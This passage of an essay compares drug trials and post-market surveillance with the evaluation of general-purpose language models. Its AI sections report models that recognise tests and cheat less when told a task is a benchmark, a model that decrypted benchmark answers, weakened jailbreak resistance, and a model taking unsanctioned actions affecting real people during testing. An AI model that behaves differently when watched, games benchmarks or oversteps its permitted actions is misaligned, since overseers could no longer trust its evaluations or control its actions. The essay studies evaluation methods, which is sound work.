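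For decades the FDA generally asked for two trials, each "convincing on its own". The chance that both would wrongly favor a drug that doesn't work is 6 in 10,000 only if chance is the sole source of error. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or measure an outcome that means little to patients, the second will have the same flaw as the first. Prasad and Makary use this to argue that a regulator learns more from the quality of a trial than from the number of trials, and they are right on this point.

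The number of trials a company runs also matters. A useless drug that goes through ten trials has about a 22% chance of passing at least one and a 2.5% chance of passing at least two. If a company could run ten trials and hide the failures, the two-trial rule would protect patients only about as well as a single trial run by an honest company. For this reason, applicants have to report failed trials too.

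The 250 useless drugs that pass are a share of the useless drugs tested, but doctors would rather know what share of the approved drugs are useless. That share depends on how many of the drugs tested actually work. The table assumes that a trial detects 90% of the drugs that work.

| Tested drugs that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
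|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

A second trial removes only a small remaining doubt if half of the candidate drugs work, but if only one in a hundred does, most of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. So a regulator who wants to rely on one trial needs some other reason to think that the drug was likely to work before it was tested. A well-understood mechanism is an obvious one, provided that people can tell a correct mechanism from one that merely sounds convincing.

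### The heart-rhythm drugs

Cardiologists in the 1980s thought they had sound reason to expect the drugs encainide and flecainide to prevent deaths among heart attack survivors. Survivors often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppress these beats. The FDA had approved them for heart rhythm disorders on evidence that they suppressed abnormal beats, and doctors were giving drugs of this kind to large numbers of heart attack survivors.

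The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the inference. Its investigators first gave the drugs openly to survivors and kept only those patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug that had worked or take a placebo. This design favored the theory, since every patient in the comparison had already responded as predicted. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results, which covered an average follow-up of ten months.

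| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them. Most of what cardiologists believed about them was true. The drugs blocked their known molecular target, a channel that lets sodium into heart cells, and they reduced extra beats. But cardiologists wrongly inferred that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The extra beats were a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them did not repair. Slowing electrical signals through damaged muscle can also set off the dangerous rhythms that doctors were trying to prevent.

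CAST is stronger evidence against relying on mechanisms than the theory behind the radical mastectomy, because the pharmacology in CAST was good and the error still killed patients. A doctor watching individual patients would have had little chance of noticing the harm, because their heart recordings improved and she already feared that they might die suddenly. Researchers needed a comparison group to see that deaths had more than doubled.

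Knowing a drug's mechanism is still valuable. Prasad and Makary themselves give the example of imatinib, which treats chronic myeloid leukaemia by blocking the abnormal enzyme that drives it. The FDA approved the drug in 2001 because patients' blood counts improved, without waiting to see whether they lived longer. Patients did live longer. US deaths from the disease fell sharply as doctors adopted the drug, and Swedish data show patients' life expectancy returning to normal.

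Imatinib and flecainide each had a known target and improved a measurement as the theory predicted. But researchers had good evidence that the abnormal enzyme caused the leukaemia, while cardiologists knew only that extra beats were associated with sudden death. This difference is easy to see in hindsight. Prasad and Makary could choose imatinib as an example because it had turned out well, and in 1986 many cardiologists would have spoken about flecainide with similar confidence.

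### Mechanism beside a single trial

US law has let evidence about a drug's mechanism count towards approval since 1997, when Congress allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence". This evidence can include animal studies, trials in a related disease or the record of similar drugs. ECA Academy's *FDA issues draft Guidance on Confirmatory Evidence of Clinical Trials* reports that an earlier FDA draft also listed evidence about mechanism.

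The FDA has used this power often. According to Arnold & Porter, roughly half of the drugs it approved in 2025 had one supporting phase 3 study. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed every novel drug the agency approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were more often based on one study than on any other number. The practice is older in cancer. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a cancer-drug developer recalls debating in the 1990s whether she needed one trial or two, and says she has never run two for an approval since.

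In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the FDA's default for all new drugs. They argued that the demand for two trials dated from a time when companies tested substances with little idea of what they did. Now, they said, laboratories work out a drug's "precise mechanism of action", and regulators can check both whether it changes the body as predicted and whether patients live longer. A second pivotal trial can cost between $30 million and $150 million and take years. Arnold & Porter point out that companies used to have to justify offering a single trial, while under the new default FDA staff would have to justify asking for another.

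Prasad and Makary kept several exceptions. The FDA may still ask for more trials if the first has a weakness, or if it measures a short-term or surrogate outcome (one that stands in for what patients care about, as blood counts did for imatinib). It may also ask for more if the drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". They don't define these words. Lithium seems to qualify, since nobody has settled which of its many effects calms mania. Dronedarone, the heart-rhythm drug with properties of all four standard classes, might too. A company could still win approval for such a drug, but it might need to run an extra trial that it could skip for a well-explained one.

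The argument is reasonable when the mechanism is as well established as imatinib's, but it is weaker for the average new drug. London's figure is that half of the drugs in the last stage of trials fail. Most of those drugs had a theory behind them, so the failure rate is a fair measure of how far developers' theories can be trusted. The exception for surrogate outcomes is also hard to reconcile with imatinib, the argument's best example, because the FDA approved it on a surrogate outcome.

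In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former officials complained more about the process than about the science. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data supported the decision and whether anyone had consulted the FDA's own drug reviewers. He called it "very dangerous" for two people to change the review process with a two-page editorial. Robert Califf, the former commissioner, found the factors in the article reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial, but thought the policy needed far more explanation. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the FDA's drug centre, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the shift and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

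### The plausible mechanism framework

Some diseases have too few patients for an ordinary trial. A child may carry a mutation that no other known patient has, which leaves no one to assign to a control group. Researchers can now sometimes design a therapy to correct that one mutation. The first person to receive a personalised gene-editing therapy was an infant known as Baby KJ.

On February 23, 2026, a few days after the one-trial article, the FDA issued draft guidance for such cases. It covers mainly gene editing and RNA-based therapies for rare diseases that kill or severely disable. As Arnold & Porter summarise it, the "plausible mechanism" framework has five elements:

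1. The company identifies a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality and shows a clear connection between it and the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that abnormality or on a step close to it in the chain of causes.
3. Doctors have a good record of how the disease develops in patients who go untreated.
4. Tests confirm that the therapy hit its target, for example that it edited the gene.
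5. The patients improve, or the disease takes a better course than it otherwise would.

Under the framework, the company still needs one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence, though it may count the first use in humans as that study and may compare the patients with records of untreated ones. Knowing the mechanism helps rule out other explanations for an improvement, which random assignment normally does. If a disease always gets worse without treatment, doctors know its cause, the therapy has demonstrably removed that cause, and the child then gets better, few other explanations remain. The company must also show that neither another treatment nor natural variation in the disease could reasonably account for the improvement. The FDA expects to require more data after approval on safety and on whether the benefit lasts.

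Despite its name, the framework requires much more than a plausible explanation, and the heart-rhythm drugs would have failed it. They met the fourth element, because recordings showed that they suppressed the extra beats. But they did not meet the first, because nobody had shown that the beats caused the deaths, and the fifth would have required doctors to look at survival.

Much of the criticism concerns who may use it. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for therapies that treat one patient or a handful. They note that the draft requires companies to explain why a randomized trial is infeasible. But the FDA's leaders had suggested in a November 2025 article that common diseases might qualify too, and Tracy Beth Høeg, then head of the drug centre, said the agency would not limit the framework to ultra-rare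 diseases. Lynch and Joffe fear that a broad reading would inappropriately lower the FDA's standards. Their worry seems justified, because a company can run a randomized trial when thousands of patients are available, and CAST shows what may go wrong if it argues from mechanism instead.

The draft would let a company apply evidence from a therapy for one mutation to a therapy for another mutation in the same gene. Craven (2026), in *Former officials propose changes to FDA’s plausible mechanism pathway*, reports that former commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Maarika Kimbrell, who used to direct the FDA's office of new drug policy, want the final version to specify how similar the molecular mechanism must be before a company may do this. The threshold matters because the evidence could come from a single child.

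### Where the two policies stand in December 2026

Both policies came from leaders who have since left. Makary resigned in May 2026 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), and his successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective on December 4. Sara Brenner will also lead the agency on an interim basis, after the White House withdrew a nominee in November (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Prasad's former centre and the drug centre both got new permanent directors in September (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains 'continuity' as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*).

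The one-trial article no longer has official standing, if it ever did. At a House hearing in July, Representative Diana DeGette complained that Makary had announced major policies in journal articles and podcasts, leaving researchers unsure what was official (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Diamantas then told her in a private letter that the FDA would return to its normal methods, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026). RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* also covers the reversal.

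The idea behind the article has survived, because by then the FDA had put it into a formal draft. The FDA announced *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) in June, a month after Makary left. The revised guidance explains how companies in any area of medicine can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence. It gives much the same reason as Prasad and Makary, that scientists now understand biology better. In late August the FDA still marked the document "Not for implementation". Comments were due by September 22, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind the agency. The 1997 law remains in force, so the FDA can keep approving drugs on one trial whatever happens to the draft.

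This draft gives mechanism a smaller role than the article does. The 2019 version had a separate heading for a single trial with "strong mechanistic support", which the FDA has replaced with broader categories. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency generally expects strong confirmation to come from related trials, and the more indirect the confirmation is, the more persuasive the main trial must be. Early-phase evidence about a drug's mechanism can still help, but apparently as a supplement to a trial that is already highly persuasive. The FDA also warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax for a single trial of a drug that was unlikely to work, as the table of useless drugs above would suggest.

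The plausible mechanism framework is also still a draft, as far as anyone outside the FDA can tell. Gottlieb and Kimbrell expected the agency to move towards a final version later in 2026, but in October it instead opened a wider Rare Disease Framework Initiative and asked for public comment. In the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), published on November 5, Diamantas said the agency was still designing the new framework. It is unclear how the two will fit together, and Brenner may have other plans. Companies can use both of the February policies as a guide to the FDA's thinking, but they can't rely on either.

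### How far a mechanism can replace a trial

Probability theory gives a rough way to compare evidence from trials with evidence about a drug's mechanism. If a trial detects 90% of working drugs and passes 2.5% of useless ones, a success is 36 times as likely with a working drug as with a useless one, so each success multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. Suppose that one in ten drugs of some kind works, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Two successful trials raise those odds to 144 to 1. One successful trial gives the same result if evidence about the mechanism has already raised the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

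That is a high bar for a mechanism to meet. If about half of the drugs in late trials fail, a typical developer's theory and early trials together justify only about even odds that a drug works. One successful late trial then leaves roughly 1 chance in 37 that the drug is useless. That risk may be acceptable for a fatal disease with no treatment, but it probably isn't for a new painkiller, since patients have other options and the company can easily find more volunteers.

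The error rate of a randomized trial follows from its design, and any statistician can check it. By contrast, researchers have to judge how much a mechanism should raise the odds that a drug works, and the cardiologists of the 1980s judged badly. Their successors can do better by testing each link in the mechanism separately, as the plausible mechanism framework requires, but then much of the evidence again comes from experiments rather than theory.

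US rules reflect this exchange, though nobody designed them as a single scale. The Animal Rule is at the far end. It covers products such as treatments for nerve gas or anthrax, where testing their effectiveness in people would mean poisoning or infecting them.

| Route to approval | Evidence that patients benefit | What the company must know about mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials | Two adequate and well-controlled trials | Nothing |
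| One trial with confirmatory evidence | One such trial | Nothing, if the confirmation comes from elsewhere |
| Plausible mechanism (draft) | One study, perhaps of very few patients, often compared with records of untreated ones | The cause of the disease, and that the therapy acted on it |
| Animal Rule | None from humans; well-controlled animal studies | How the toxic agent does harm and how the product prevents it, reasonably well |

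The less a company can learn about a drug from patients, the more it has to understand about how the drug works. A company with enough trials doesn't need to know the mechanism, but it can't skip testing even when the mechanism is well established. Under the Animal Rule, for example, it must still show that the product works in animals and is safe in people.

A company can show that an unexplained drug works only if it can run good trials. Lithium's makers could, because many people have mania, doctors can recognise it, and one dose range suits most patients. A company that did not know in advance who would use its product, or for what, would have trouble designing the first trial.

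## Testing a general-purpose model the way a drug is tested

A drug company can plan a trial without knowing its drug's mechanism because every tablet contains the same substance and the company has chosen a dose and an indication, meaning the condition and kind of patient the drug is for. It can also recruit people who have the condition, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as improvement. The substance also acts on the body the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. The developer of a general-purpose model has some of these advantages only in part and lacks others.

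### Uses without a label

A drug's indication, the condition it is meant to treat, determines whom researchers recruit and what they measure. A developer that releases a language model to the public has no equivalent to guide its tests. People use the same model to draft contracts, fix software and decide whether a rash needs a doctor, and the developer learns of many uses only after release. London's rule that people should use opaque systems only for tested tasks would exclude most of these uses.

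Doctors, however, often prescribe drugs off-label, meaning for a condition, patient or dose that the label doesn't cover. This is legal in the United States. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates that about 21% of office-based doctors' prescriptions are off-label, as are 50% to 75% of cancer therapies. In *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of research from 2012 to 2022, the share for children varies widely by setting, from 3.3% outside hospitals in Italy to 94% in a neonatal intensive care unit in Ireland. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* found documented off-label uses for 292 of 486 drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

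Doctors prescribe some drugs mostly for uses not on the label. The FDA approved trazodone in 1981 only for depression. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label. Doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety, where its value is uncertain.

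Society's acceptance of off-label prescribing is a weak argument against testing every use of a language model. Off-label prescribing is one of the weaker parts of the drug system, and one study found that over 70% of off-label uses lacked evidence of efficacy. A doctor who prescribes trazodone for insomnia can also rely on much of what earlier trials established about how people tolerate the drug at various doses, because a sleepless patient's liver processes trazodone much as a depressed patient's does. The doctor can be held responsible for choosing that use, and the manufacturer generally may not promote it.

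A language model has no label listing approved uses, so nobody can judge how far a new use is from the tested ones. The person who chooses the use is often the person at risk, with no professional involved, and the developer advertises the model for a wide range of uses. Evidence from one use also applies less well to others than it does for trazodone, since a model tested on discharge letters may still be unreliable about doses.

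### A product that keeps changing

A phase 3 trial typically takes one to four years, and the drug stays the same throughout. If the company alters the molecule, it has a new drug and must start again. AI developers replace their models much faster. OpenAI published four safety reports for its models in eleven weeks: the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, an update for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Anthropic announced *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) five months after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a version 5.1 in between.

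A new version is usually better at most things, but it can be worse at some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains in coding and scientific reasoning over Opus 5. But when tested as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) without Anthropic's extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). OpenAI then adjusted which requests the models refuse.

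A model can change while outsiders are testing it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that began on October 26. The testers found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. They reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release.

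A drug company can't remove a side effect from a molecule in a week, whereas OpenAI fixed the weakness before the public had the model. Developers can also rerun automated tests on each version at little cost. Frequent model changes are most disruptive to slower studies, because by the time researchers have followed users for a year, the developer may have withdrawn the model those users had.

### Dose, and users who want the harm

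Doctors manage lithium's main danger by measuring its level in the blood. No single measurement does the same for a language model, because the risk can depend on the length of a conversation, the number of attempts and the tools the model can use. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 at giving harmless replies to single messages. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer that tested only single messages would have missed both changes. Access to tools also allows a model to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests with live internet access in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs.

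Most patients would rather avoid a drug's side effects, but some users of a language model want the harmful output and will keep trying until they get it. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 99.9% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance. A person who finds wording that works can then share it, which raises the success rate for everyone else.

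Drug regulators have a similar problem with opioid painkillers, which some people deliberately misuse. In its 2015 guidance on tablets designed to be hard to abuse, the FDA asked companies to have chemists try to crush and dissolve the tablets and extract the drug, and to have recreational drug users rate how much they like the result. The equivalent for AI is red-teaming, in which developers pay people to attack a model before its release. Both methods can expose a weakness, but neither gives a failure rate that will stay accurate as attackers learn.

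### What three million clean tests would prove

Most users aren't attackers, and for them a developer can try to estimate how often the model fails. Suppose the developer checks the model's replies in n conversations drawn at random from real use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make the result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate not ruled out. The table applies this to a model that handles a billion conversations a day.

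| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

By this measure, developers can test far more thoroughly than drug companies. A trial in which 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure rules out only rates above 1 in 1,000, and regulators regularly approve drugs on about that much evidence. But doctors take up a new drug over months and years, while a developer can switch its users to a new model overnight. 1,000 failures a day would be a good record if the failures were wrong recipes, but a terrible one if the model were encouraging suicide.

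The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails in 1% of those. Those conversations would add 10,000 failures a day, ten times the maximum that seemed possible after three million tests without a failure. Another three million tests of the same kind would not reveal these failures.

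OpenAI has tried to draw such a sample. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations to evaluate the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use.

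Across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good for rates that are often a few in 100,000. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast, wrong by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. They did better when a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, and beat that assumption in 8 of 11 such cases.

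OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day undetected. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million tests. The sample left out business customers, programs that call the model directly and conversations with attached files.

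OpenAI can only replay conversations that people have already had. Mania exists whether or not anyone sells lithium, so a drug company can find patients before it sells the drug. A new model partly creates its own uses, because people bring it work that the old one couldn't do. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts to a different cause, the differences between the simulated and real software. But when OpenAI tried forecasting from public conversations two to three years old, the forecasts were worst where use had changed most, especially in technical work and work by agents.

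### Deciding what counts as a failure

Statisticians can count deaths in a drug trial with little dispute, but identifying many of a language model's failures takes judgement. Whether bad advice injures anyone also depends on what the reader does with it. Nobody can read three million conversations, so developers use another model to grade them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking to check the last reply in each conversation.

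Small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 3,000 out of three million. At a failure rate of one in a million, only about three of the three million will contain real failures. People can review 3,000 conversations, but failures that the grader misses are harder to deal with. If it misses half of them, which the developer may not know, three million clean results rule out only failure rates above two in a million.

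A benchmark score has the same weakness as the measure that misled cardiologists about flecainide. Both track something easy to count, and researchers who rely on them hope that a better result means a greater benefit to people.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike lithium, a language model might act differently in a trial, because the prompt often contains clues that the conversation is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to identify which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

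The scores are approximate and varied with the wording of the question and with which model had written the replies in the real conversations. A model that recognises a test when asked may also not consider the possibility otherwise, so other measurements look at what models do unprompted. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review transcripts of automated audits. The investigator linked signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI likewise reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

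In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because Claude Haiku 4.5 had so often described them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

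Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave models a task they could cheat on, then added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated about as often with the line (53% of runs) as without it (57%), but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, an evaluator whose tests Fable 5.2 recognised would have seen about a fifth of the cheating.

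Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse or more capable than it is. It may behave badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. So an evaluator can't simply subtract a safety margin from the scores. cheema's complaint about the 43% figure is fair because readers can't tell from the figure whether the affected choices made Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

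In a drug trial, blinding hides who is taking the drug. Patients and doctors still know that they are in a trial, and this may change how they behave, though it does not change the drug itself. Patients may take their tablets more regularly, for example, because a nurse will ask about them. Blinding does not remove this effect, but the effect is about equal in both groups, so it mostly cancels out when they are compared.

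A language model can itself recognise that it is being tested. Hiding from graders which model wrote a reply helps limit their bias, but it doesn't stop the model from replying differently because it has recognised the test. Comparing two models under identical conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because the newer one may recognise more tests. An apparent improvement in safety could then partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests.

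Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent than any drug for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Their software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, so someone at the company knew about it, but a language model can develop such behavior without anyone intending it.

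Testing under realistic conditions helps with models too. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional test material. Replayed conversations are therefore good evidence about everyday behaviour, but they help much less with severe and rare harms, because few ordinary conversations involve a chance to sabotage a power grid or build a weapon. Evaluators have to invent those situations, and models recognise invented situations as tests most easily.

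### Narrow deployments and randomized trials

Most of these difficulties are smaller when an organisation uses a model for one purpose. A hospital can fix the version and the instructions, decide which staff use the model and for what, and choose an outcome that patients care about. It can then randomise patients or doctors, as in a drug trial. Evaluation awareness also matters less, because the trial takes place during real work and the prompts need not reveal that a trial is under way.

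The largest such trial so far tested a narrow system. MASAI enrolled about 106,000 women who attended breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated each image for risk, and two radiologists read the images with the highest scores and one read the rest. Gommers, Lång and colleagues reported the main result in *The Lancet* in 2026. Over the two years after screening, doctors found cancers that screening had missed or that had developed since. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that the software was no worse, and nobody needed to explain how the software rated an image to show this. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the software group. Because the trial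 used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, Grote's worry about new settings still applies to hospitals with other equipment.

Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues ran a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained for psychotherapy, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, a significantly larger improvement than on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effects of attention and hope. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot built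 for therapy, but not for confiding in a general-purpose model without supervision.

A trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, comes closest to ordinary use of a general-purpose model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Participants often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models are now old and the participants only imagined being ill, so the exact figures probably don't describe current products. The trial is still evidence against developers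 relying on a model's exam results to show that it helps the public.

A trial's result can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to save time and afterwards believed they had. Like CAST, the trial revealed an error that experts could not see from their own experience. In February 2026 METR published data showing that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. By then many programmers were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

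Each of these trials tested one use that someone had to choose first, so a developer could not have relied on any of them to decide whether to release a model for every purpose at once. The hospitals and companies that use a model are often best placed to run a trial, since they control the task and can measure the outcome. But only the developer can change the model, and the developer decides whether to offer it for untested uses.

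## Finding harms after release and acting on them

A drug company can run excellent trials and still learn of some harms only after its product goes on sale. Regulators therefore monitor a medicine for as long as people take it, a practice called post-market surveillance or pharmacovigilance. Monitoring can work without a known mechanism, but only if people report harms and someone has the power to act on the reports.

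### Why trials miss rare harms

If a harm appears in none of n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, also applies to test conversations. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a harm can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in that trial at all. The company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If ten million people took the drug, about 1,000 of them would suffer the harm.

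Many trials are much smaller. According to Medical Xpress's *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and six months is too short to reveal a harm that takes two years to develop. The rule of three slightly overstates the upper limit for very small studies. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% level. Even by that formula, if none of the 20 volunteers in a first trial is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 14%.

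Researchers also have to separate a drug's harms from illnesses that people get anyway. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that follows 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, and sees no liver failure. The company can rule out rates above 1 per 1,000 patient-years. But if liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 each year, the drug could multiply the risk nearly a hundredfold and the trial might not show it. A count of zero is even weaker evidence if nobody looked carefully, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the search for harms was.

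### Thalidomide and the reporting systems that followed

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It soon reached more than 50 countries, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*. By 1959, German doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, a very rare malformation in which the arms or legs are short or missing. The drug never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the FDA, thought the safety data were insufficient.

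Two doctors identified the cause in 1961. The Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that close to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had malformations, compared with about 1.5% normally. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts that Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric conference in Germany at about the same time, and that a Sunday newspaper published it. The manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in Germany within days. By then the drug had harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom about 40% died.

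Neither McBride nor Lenz knew how thalidomide did its damage, and biochemists did not identify its target until 2010. The two doctors could still trace the defect to the drug because the defect was so unusual that a few cases stood out, the risk was large, and the mothers could say what they had taken. Even so, German doctors had been seeing affected babies for about two years before anyone publicly named the drug as the cause.

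Governments responded by collecting doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions in one place. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1965, and the World Health Organization set up an international programme in 1968 with ten countries. By 2019 the programme had 165 members, according to *WHODrug*, all of which send reports to a shared database, VigiBase. Doctors can file a report on suspicion alone, but most don't. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* cites estimates that British regulators hear of about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of the rest.

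### Finding a signal in the reports

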